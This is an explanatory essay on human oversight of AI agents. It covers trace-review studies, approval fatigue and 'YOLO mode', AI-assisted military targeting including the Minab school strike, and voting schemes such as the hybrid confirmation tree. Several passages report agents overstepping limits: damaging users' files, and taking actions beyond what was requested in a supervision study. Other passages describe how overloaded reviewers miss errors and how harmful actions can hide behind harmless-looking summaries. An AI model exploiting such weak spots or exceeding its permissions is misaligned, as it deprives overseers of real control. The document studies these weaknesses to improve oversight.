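AI agents usually leave a trace, a record of their actions and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Microsoft and University of Washington researchers Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

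In one study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the system could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

Another study compared three ways of summarising the trace. When the system's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the system's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They also took longest with the checklist on these tasks, about nine minutes, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. Participants who accepted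 a wrong answer often said that the system's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the plan was sensible while hiding a mistake in how the system carried it out.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary one for the other four. The target was five minutes per answer.

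| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two correct judgements out of 48 (37 instead of 35), which is not a meaningful gain. The new display made people faster at recognising errors, but also more confident when they missed one. The researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed, which appeared when the system reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. All of these estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The researchers also prepared the checklists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

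Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They found it much harder to tell whether the system had searched thoroughly. Similarly, a physician with four minutes for review can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight and compare one laboratory value with the original, but she can't repeat the agents' search for drug interactions or find out whether they overlooked an earlier scan.

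Reading only the end of a record is a particularly poor way to save time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent AI systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In a 100-message discussion, that would be around message 18, so a physician who had time to read only the last 30 messages would see the agents building on the error but not where it began.

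In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person with enough time might therefore have caught many of these errors without any outside information. But Wang and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to annotate the records after the fact, so their study doesn't show what a busy person would notice. They also left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they were too long to read in one pass. At 240 words a minute, a person would need more than two hours to read a record of that length.

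### How does overload turn into routine approval?

A reviewer with too little time can still approve every case on schedule. Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation: agents produce more activity than people can scrutinise, and each additional agent makes it worse. According to Reid and colleagues, people start to trust the system too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve without thinking. Over time they may disengage from the work and lose the skills they need to judge it. All of this can happen long before a serious mistake exposes it.

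Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with less practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails. On a treatment committee, a physician who approves the agents' plans all year may write few of her own. She could then find it harder to recognise a bad plan, even when she has plenty of time.

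Both accounts are arguments from earlier research, mostly on other kinds of automation. Neither is based on tracking overseers of AI agents to see whether their attention and skill declined in this order. The experiments described above partly support these accounts, since they found greater reliance on AI under a deadline and more grants when examiners had fewer hours, but they do not show that months of approving agents' decisions would weaken a physician's skill.

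There is more direct evidence that people stop reviewing when requests become too frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems that AI agents had caused with people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode", to avoid what could be hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not tell the user what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script may look routine while the script contains commands that the user never sees.

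These figures describe problems that people reported, so they can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is. Many users may choose it and never have an accident. The figures do show that some people give up on review openly, by changing a setting, whereas a physician who approves every plan unread leaves no such sign.

Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued in its response that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, but they also see how customers use their products. The Consensus also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who deliberately cause approval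 fatigue or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

Telling an overloaded physician to pay more attention would do little good. If she has four minutes for a case that takes 13 minutes to read, she can read one file properly only by neglecting two or three others. Following an accurate panel may then be her best choice for each patient, as Aghion and Tirole's model of authority implies. To give her enough time to review each case, the hospital has to assign fewer cases, shorten the records or add reviewers.

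A hospital can look for signs of saturation before a patient is harmed. Reid and colleagues suggest recording how long reviewers spend on each case, how many cases they approve per hour and how often they overrule the agents. If the physician approves a 3,200-word case after 30 seconds, she can have read only about 120 words of it at her normal speed. A longer time doesn't prove that she read the whole case, because she may have left the file open while she answered the telephone.

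A hospital can measure the effect of time pressure by planting known errors, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, and comparing how many reviewers catch under their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. If a physician finds nine of ten planted errors when she has 15 minutes per case but only four when she has four minutes, the shortage of time makes her miss five more. If she finds four either way, more time will not help, and the hospital should look at her training or the information she receives.

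## What has happened when people approved AI-assisted military targets at speed?

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best-documented recent case of people approving high-risk AI recommendations at speed. According to public accounts, software recommended targets and people approved them. The accounts do not describe AI agents deliberating or voting, so the arrangement resembles an advisory panel more than a voting committee.

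### How does a target pass through Maven?

The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The system is part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains. It now combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and reports on enemy troops. It helps find possible targets, compares available weapons and offers a commander options for an attack. It includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by strategic importance, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*.

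The military calls the steps from detecting a target to attacking it the "kill chain". *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on anonymous officials, reports that these steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Maven software is used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review, so later reviewers see a target after the software has been used to help make the case for it.

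Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, as The New Indian Express reported in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesperson, told Manson in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification.

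Whether AI gives analysts more time to verify targets depends on how the military uses the time saved. Suppose a team has 100 hours and each target takes 30 minutes to prepare and 30 minutes to verify, so the team can process 100 targets. If AI cuts preparation to two minutes, the team can spend 58 minutes verifying each target. But if its commander asks for 1,000 targets in the same 100 hours, the team has only four minutes to verify each one.

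In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, says the military uses AI systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

### How long did reviewers have for each target?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Newsmax cites. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

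We can't tell from these intervals how long a person spent on each target. By the capacity condition for reviewers, 20 people working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost 29 minutes on each of the first day's targets, and 100 people could have spent 2.4 hours. But if one commander had to approve every target in those 24 hours, he would have had 86 seconds for each, however many analysts worked under him.

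The military could also have checked targets before the war began. If 20 reviewers had spent ten 12-hour days on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had 2.4 hours for each. If they had spent only one day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each.

There is no public count of the reviewers. The available staffing figures describe how much labour Maven saves on other work. According to Republic World, 20 soldiers with Maven did work in earlier exercises that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir has an interest in choosing impressive examples, but even a much smaller saving would mean fewer people handle each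 target and have a chance to notice something wrong.

More is known about how the target lists were prepared. Officials were choosing targets before 28 February, so not all of the first day's strikes were decided that day. But the officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand in the last days of February for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise the targets. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. These times exclude any time lawyers or commanders then spent reviewing the lists.

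### What went wrong at Minab?

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, based on UN and Iranian officials.

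The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to satellite analysis cited by Livingstone. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

US intelligence records still classified the site as military. *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (ARY News, 2026) cites people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, who said Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the Los Angeles Times, the error went uncorrected because an analyst who noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site then went into Maven under its old classification,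 along with other potential targets, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

It is still unclear whether anyone verified the target. Perhaps nobody compared the record with recent satellite images, or someone did and missed the change, or someone raised a doubt that others ignored. The Pentagon has not released the findings that could settle this.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done all it could to confirm that the site was military, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly rejected the criticism and said that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee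 News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told the Los Angeles Times, although it is unclear why they expected this. Maven may not have had such a check. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are correct, some staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, while Palantir considered the record the government's responsibility.

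Another safeguard was missing because of staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The officials said military leaders had also decided not to involve the team in planning.

The cuts could have affected whether anyone checked the school. For example, if each specialist had had time to check 100 targets before the war, ten specialists could have checked all 1,000 of the first day's targets. One specialist choosing targets at random would have had a 10% chance of checking the school. The Los Angeles Times notes that it is uncertain whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

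The Minab reviewers therefore lacked accurate information as well as time. Checking a recent satellite image for a few minutes might have revealed the error, while another hour with the same record probably would not have. More reviewers would also have helped little if they had all relied on the same database, because it contained the error.

### Was AI to blame?

The New Indian Express points out that the known error was in the military's record of the school site and was years older than the campaign. The officials' account suggests that some staff relied too much on Maven to find such errors. The public evidence doesn't show that an AI system chose the school on its own or mistook it for a base in an image.

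Sankar disputes even that, calling the Bloomberg reporting wrong. He said the likely cause was human error, but advised waiting for the final investigation. But human error can include overreliance on AI. If a reviewer approves a target because she wrongly assumes the software has checked it, she has made an error that would not have happened without the software.

O'Connor reports a similar view from former officials, who say the AI systems largely worked as programmed but the people using them may be unable to keep up. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in past operations often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors if it only copies the existing process. His explanation fits well with what is known about Minab.

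People have also made deadly targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigations blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. So Minab alone can't show that AI makes such errors more likely.

Critics mainly question whether human approval still provides control at this speed. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Feldstein said that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets and that mistakes would follow. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign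 it.

Speed can also save lives. Patricia Brennan, the US Air Force officer who wrote The Washington Institute's analysis, cites a commander who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. She also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

Approving quickly helps much more when the military is warned of an approaching missile than when it is attacking a building. The school had stood in the same place for years. Striking many sites at once may have stopped Iran from responding, but the military could have checked each one in the preceding weeks.

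After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, the school's record was probably not the only one with problems, and software can help find them, though it is unknown how many the function misses.

### Did civilian harm rise after Maven reached Somalia?

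The record from Somalia is longer. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
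| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is small enough that it could be due to chance.

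The analysis can't establish whether Maven caused any of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, the US government loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Both changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without AI.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This fairly challenges claims that AI makes targeting more precise, but the same data cannot show that AI increased the harm per strike.

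Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, who was in it.

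### What does secrecy leave unknown?

The Pentagon began its Minab investigation in March 2026, and officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor reported that the findings were still secret on 26 November. Even basic facts about AI's role are hard to confirm. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24, quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying she had no reason to believe that AI was involved in targeting in Iran, but needed to know "for a fact". Months earlier, Central Command had publicly described its use of AI tools in the campaign.

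The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In an early exception, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq in 2024. The military later admitted that those strikes had killed a civilian, according to Airwars. Without more such disclosures, outsiders can't compare the error rates of targets chosen with and without AI. They also can't calculate an error rate from one known disaster among more than 1,000 targets, because other mistakes may never have become public.

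The missing records could show whether human approval worked as a safeguard. The most useful records would show how many recommended targets reviewers refused, how long they spent on each, and whether they looked at recent images. The Pentagon could also compare the error rate among targets it finalised in the rushed last days of February with the rate among those it approved later, when the pace was slower. If the two groups contained similar targets, a higher error rate in the first would suggest that lack of time weakened the review. That comparison requires someone to investigate the results of the strikes. Lewis considers such investigation more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without it a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

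## Which arrangements make the person's judgement count?

Giving the overseer more power does not always improve decisions. If a physician judges 75% of plans correctly, a panel judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent, letting her overrule the panel whenever they disagree corrects 15 errors in every 100 plans but introduces 20. With a panel that is right 95% of the time, she would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 24.

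A person can therefore worsen the decisions of a system that is better than she is. If both kinds of error do equal harm, her overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are correct.

### How far ahead are AI panels?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents imitate a panel of physicians. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses (Libnanews, *Medical Diagnosis*). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% with reference materials and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

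Other results support this. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), from Microsoft, reported that an earlier version scored up to 85% on cases from the same journal. Another study in *Science* found that a single model, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, some using real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

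Most of MAI-DxO's lead came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt was right on 78.9% of the hard cases, so the panel added only about four points, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The panel also cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained much more from the panel, with its accuracy rising from 46% to nearly 69%.

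The physicians worked alone, although specialists or whole teams usually handle such hard cases. The patients were also simulated, and when a record did not contain the answer to a question, the simulation could generate one. Clinicians who checked 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them, so the reference diagnoses in the unchecked records probably contain errors too.

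The study compared physicians with the system, so it does not show what they would achieve together. A physician who is right in 36% of hard cases could still improve the result if she knew when she was right to disagree with the system. Microsoft's next study, at a hospital in Boston, will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions for real patients, so it will also measure the two separately.

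### When do people and AI do better together?

People and AI often do worse together than the better of the two would alone, according to a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others. People are more likely to improve the result in cases where they outperform the AI, but those cases are hard to identify when the AI is better on average.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured an AI fact-checker's confidence when judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

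The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the workers' majority vote decide only those sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

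Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted passages, without the AI's verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right, but worse than unaided people where it was wrong. With the quoted passages and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

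Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced people brought the combined system to 90.3% without any help. Quoted passages no longer improved their judgement, and the full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made it worse. A hospital would therefore have to keep checking which cases its physicians should decide and what information they should see, because both depend on how skilled the physicians and the AI are.

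Confidence may also be harder to measure with other models. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, and a model that gives the same answer 50 times looks certain even when it is wrong.

### Why keep a person who is less accurate?

One reason to involve a person is accuracy, and another is that some questions are about what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. For example, the patient should decide whether three more months of life are worth the side effects, however accurate a panel has been on past cases. The physician should therefore ask the patient before the agents begin.

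Accountability is a different reason to include a person. A hospital can hold a physician responsible for a decision in a way that it can't with an algorithm. But this is fair only if she had a real chance to decide otherwise, and a physician who signs 480 plans a day doesn't have one.

People may also be useful in unusual cases. AI systems have uneven abilities, so one that is better than people on average can still fail badly on a particular problem. A physician at the bedside may notice something that isn't in the file. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this benefit. If she prevents one death in 1,000 plans but causes ten unnecessary blood tests, she does more good than harm even though she lowers the panel's accuracy.

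### How does the hybrid confirmation tree work?

The hybrid confirmation tree is a procedure that lets people overrule an AI system only when two of them independently reach the same view. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse it for decisions with two options, such as accepting or rejecting a plan:

1. A physician and the AI system judge the plan independently.
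2. If they agree, their verdict stands.
3. If they disagree, a second physician judges the plan, and her verdict is final.

For a treatment committee, the panel's joint verdict can serve as the AI judgement. Let h be the accuracy of each physician and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume all errors are independent. The final verdict is right in three situations.

| Situation | Probability | With h = 0.75 and a = 0.80 |
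|---|---|---|
| First physician and AI both right | h × a | 60.0% |
| First physician right, AI wrong, second physician right | h × (1 − a) × h | 11.25% |
| First physician wrong, AI right, second physician right | (1 − h) × a × h | 15.0% |
| Total | | 86.25% |

The tree is therefore right about 86.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI and 75% for one physician. A majority vote among three physicians would reach 84.4%. The second physician is needed only when the first one and the AI disagree, which happens in 35% of cases, so the tree uses 1.35 human judgements per plan on average. Three physicians who stop voting once two of them agree would need an average of 2.375.

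The tree departs from the AI's verdict only when both physicians disagree with it, so it is more accurate than the AI only if two physicians who agree are more reliable than the AI. If each physician is right with probability h and their errors are independent, two who agree are right with probability h² / (h² + (1 − h)²), which is 90% when h is 75%.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the tree | Plans that need a second physician |
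|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 35% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 95% | 91.9% | 27.5% |

If the AI is right 95% of the time, adding the physicians lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. A hospital might accept lower accuracy for the sake of accountability, but it should know that it is doing so.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether defendants were rearrested. It was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes among 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset. People tended to make the same mistakes as each other and, to a lesser extent, as the AI, so two people who agreed were less reliable than the formula assumes.

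The hospital can adjust the tree by making the AI stricter, which is much easier than training physicians to make fewer errors of one kind. If the AI recognises 95% of bad plans but only 60% of good ones, instead of 80% of each, the tree's false acceptances fall from 13.8 to 8.1 per 100 bad plans, while its false rejections rise from 13.8 to 21.3 per 100 good ones.

### Is it better than asking the AI for advice?

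The usual alternative is to show the AI's verdict to one person, who then decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements on ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and fake news headlines. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage came from extra human work.

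The tree did better when the AI was right and worse when the AI was wrong. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Situation | Person who received advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | Switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases | Agreed with the AI in 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | Kept the right answer in 80% of cases | Rejected the AI's answer in 47% |

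People who received advice usually stuck to their first answer, which made them miss good advice but protected them against bad advice. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend. She often supported the AI when it was right, but she made the same mistake as the AI in about half the cases where the first person had caught it. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree did better on average.

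This is a serious weakness in an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's errors. But the people in these datasets had one AI adviser, and the comparison might look different with a panel. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants kept only 21% to 42% of their right answers when three advisers unanimously contradicted them. If physicians abandoned right answers that often, the second person's 47% would be an improvement. Nobody seems to have compared the tree with advice from a unanimous panel of agents.

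The second person's accuracy makes a large difference. Among people whose unaided accuracy was in the lowest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the second person came from the top third. When the second person also came from the lowest third, the tree did about one point worse than advice. A hospital could therefore let a junior doctor judge every plan and call in a senior one only for disagreements.

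Both papers reconstructed the tree from judgements that people had made separately, so the second person never knew that her colleague and the machine had disagreed. In a hospital she would know, because she would be called only when they disagreed. Knowing this might make her more careful or more likely to side with her colleague.

### What does the tree miss?

The tree can't catch an error that the first physician and the AI share, because no second physician sees the plan. In the example, both are wrong about 5 plans in every 100. These 5 errors make up more than a third of the tree's 13.75.

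Shared errors make this worse. Suppose each physician still judges 75% of plans correctly, but misjudges half, rather than a quarter, of the plans that the AI gets wrong. The first physician and the AI are then both wrong on 10 of every 100 plans, and the tree's accuracy falls from 86.3% to 82.2%. Fewer cases need a second physician, 25% instead of 35%, so a hospital that tracked only the rate of disagreement might conclude that the arrangement was working better.

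A second physician could also check the agreed verdicts. If errors are independent, about one agreed verdict in 13 is wrong. The second physician recognises three-quarters of those errors, so she has to review about 17 agreed plans to catch one error. At ten minutes per plan, that takes nearly three hours, and she also disputes four correct verdicts. This could be worthwhile before an organ transplant, but not for a tablet that the patient can stop taking next week.

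Checking a random sample takes less work, but it leaves most shared errors uncorrected, and the hospital mainly learns how often they occur. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes such audits, which measure how well an arrangement works, from overrides, which change the decision at hand.

### How much does blind judgement help?

The tree depends on blind judgements. Wang simulated what happens when members see someone else's answer before giving their own. One AI agent proposed an answer, and three others reviewed it. Each was right 90% of the time, and in 10% of cases a single random draw decided whether all four were right or all four were wrong. In the exposed version, each reviewer saw the proposal and had an 80% chance of copying it.

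| Outcome | Blind review | Exposed review with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| All reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All reviewers approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |

Copying almost cancelled the benefit of having reviewers, leaving the panel wrong nearly as often as one agent alone, which would have been wrong 10% of the time. It also made the panel look more reliable, because the reviewers agreed more often. The simulation involved no people and its results follow from its assumptions, so they show how much damage copying could do, but they don't show how much real agents copy.

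It may be impossible to tell from the final votes whether members copied each other. Wang gives an example with two agents in which shared errors and copying produce the same pattern of votes. Hiding the proposal helps only if the cause is copying, because agents that learned the same mistake will each make it without seeing the proposal. A hospital can distinguish copying from shared errors by recording each member's first opinion and when that member saw the others' opinions.

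When the simulated agents did not copy, blind review had the same error rate as exposed review and only a slightly higher cost. It takes the physician more time because she has to work through the case without the panel's help. It also took the hurried participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment more time.

As a compromise, the agents could give the physician the relevant scans, laboratory values and guideline passages, and she could judge the plan before seeing their conclusions. Jain and colleagues found that evidence without a verdict helped people most, at least until they had more practice. The physician would still need the original file, because the agents choose which evidence to show her.

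The best place for a person also depends on how much the agents' errors overlap. Wang searched for the most accurate arrangement within a fixed budget, with people who were wrong 20% of the time and agents that were wrong 10% of the time. When the agents' errors were independent, the best arrangement used seven agents and no people. When the agents always made the same errors, the best arrangement was the hybrid confirmation tree, which uses a person, one blind agent and a second person to settle disagreements. People can therefore still improve a committee's accuracy when the agents are more accurate than they are, if the agents all fail on the same cases.

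### Which cases should go to a person?

A hospital that can't review every plan properly has to choose which ones to send to a physician. Disagreement among the agents is an obvious signal. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this signal in a system that predicts hospital admissions for heart disease. One specialist model reads reports of heart ultrasound scans, another reads electrocardiograms, and GPT-4o combines their findings. The system refers a case to a clinician when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The score combines low confidence, disagreement between the specialist models and jumps in the chain of reasoning.

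The system referred 114 of 613 cases from real patients, or 18.6%. Its predictions were clearly less accurate on these than on the rest, so the score picked out harder cases. But the score did not reflect how serious a mistake would be, and its measure of confidence reflected how predictable the wording was rather than whether the finding was medically correct.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also made the threshold adjust automatically. It rose slightly each time the clinician accepted the system's answer, so the system referred fewer cases, and it fell with each correction. This reduced referrals to 97 and made them better targeted, but the study used the answer key in place of a clinician, so it didn't account for fatigue. A real physician who approved everything because she was tired would raise the threshold with every approval, and the system would refer fewer and fewer cases to her.

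Referring plans to a person when the agents disagree also fails if the agents copy each other or share an error, because they then agree. The hospital should compare the verdicts the agents give before seeing each other's. It also needs another rule for plans that all the agents approve.

That rule can depend on risk and reversibility. A plan that could kill the patient or cannot be undone goes to a physician, however confident the agents are. The drawback is that she will spend much of her time reviewing serious plans that are sound. The hospital must also classify the plans correctly, and it would be unwise to leave the classification entirely to the agents whose work she is checking.

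However, sending a risky case to a person does not stop it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise one AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on an AI reviewer. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

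The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had personally approved 133. The study covered everyday tasks and a single agent, but it suggests that a hospital should settle some questions in advance. The hospital could, for example, ban any plan that exceeds a drug's maximum dose instead of asking a busy physician each time.

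### Does it help to protect dissent?

Tsuchiya and Baba found that one dissenting adviser can make people much less likely to abandon a right answer, but it also makes them less likely to accept good advice. A hospital could guarantee some dissent by assigning one agent to argue against every plan, but an objection that appears every time wouldn't warn people that a particular plan is bad. The minority reports in Prakash's procedure have the same problem.

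The evidence for staged disagreement is also weak. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues showed people two AI arguments, one for each verdict. This avoided overreliance, but people were no more accurate than without help, even where the AI was right.

Protecting real disagreement seems better. The committee can keep every member's blind verdict in the record, including those that members later changed, so that discussion can't erase an objection. It can also let any physician send a plan to a colleague for review without majority support or proof that the plan is bad. This will lead to extra reviews, some of them unnecessary, and physicians won't use the right if the hospital counts those against them.

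### What should happen when time runs out?

Reserving time for review helps only if the hospital also limits the number of cases. If a rule just locked the "approve" button for ten minutes, an overloaded physician would still have a queue, and she could spend the time answering email.

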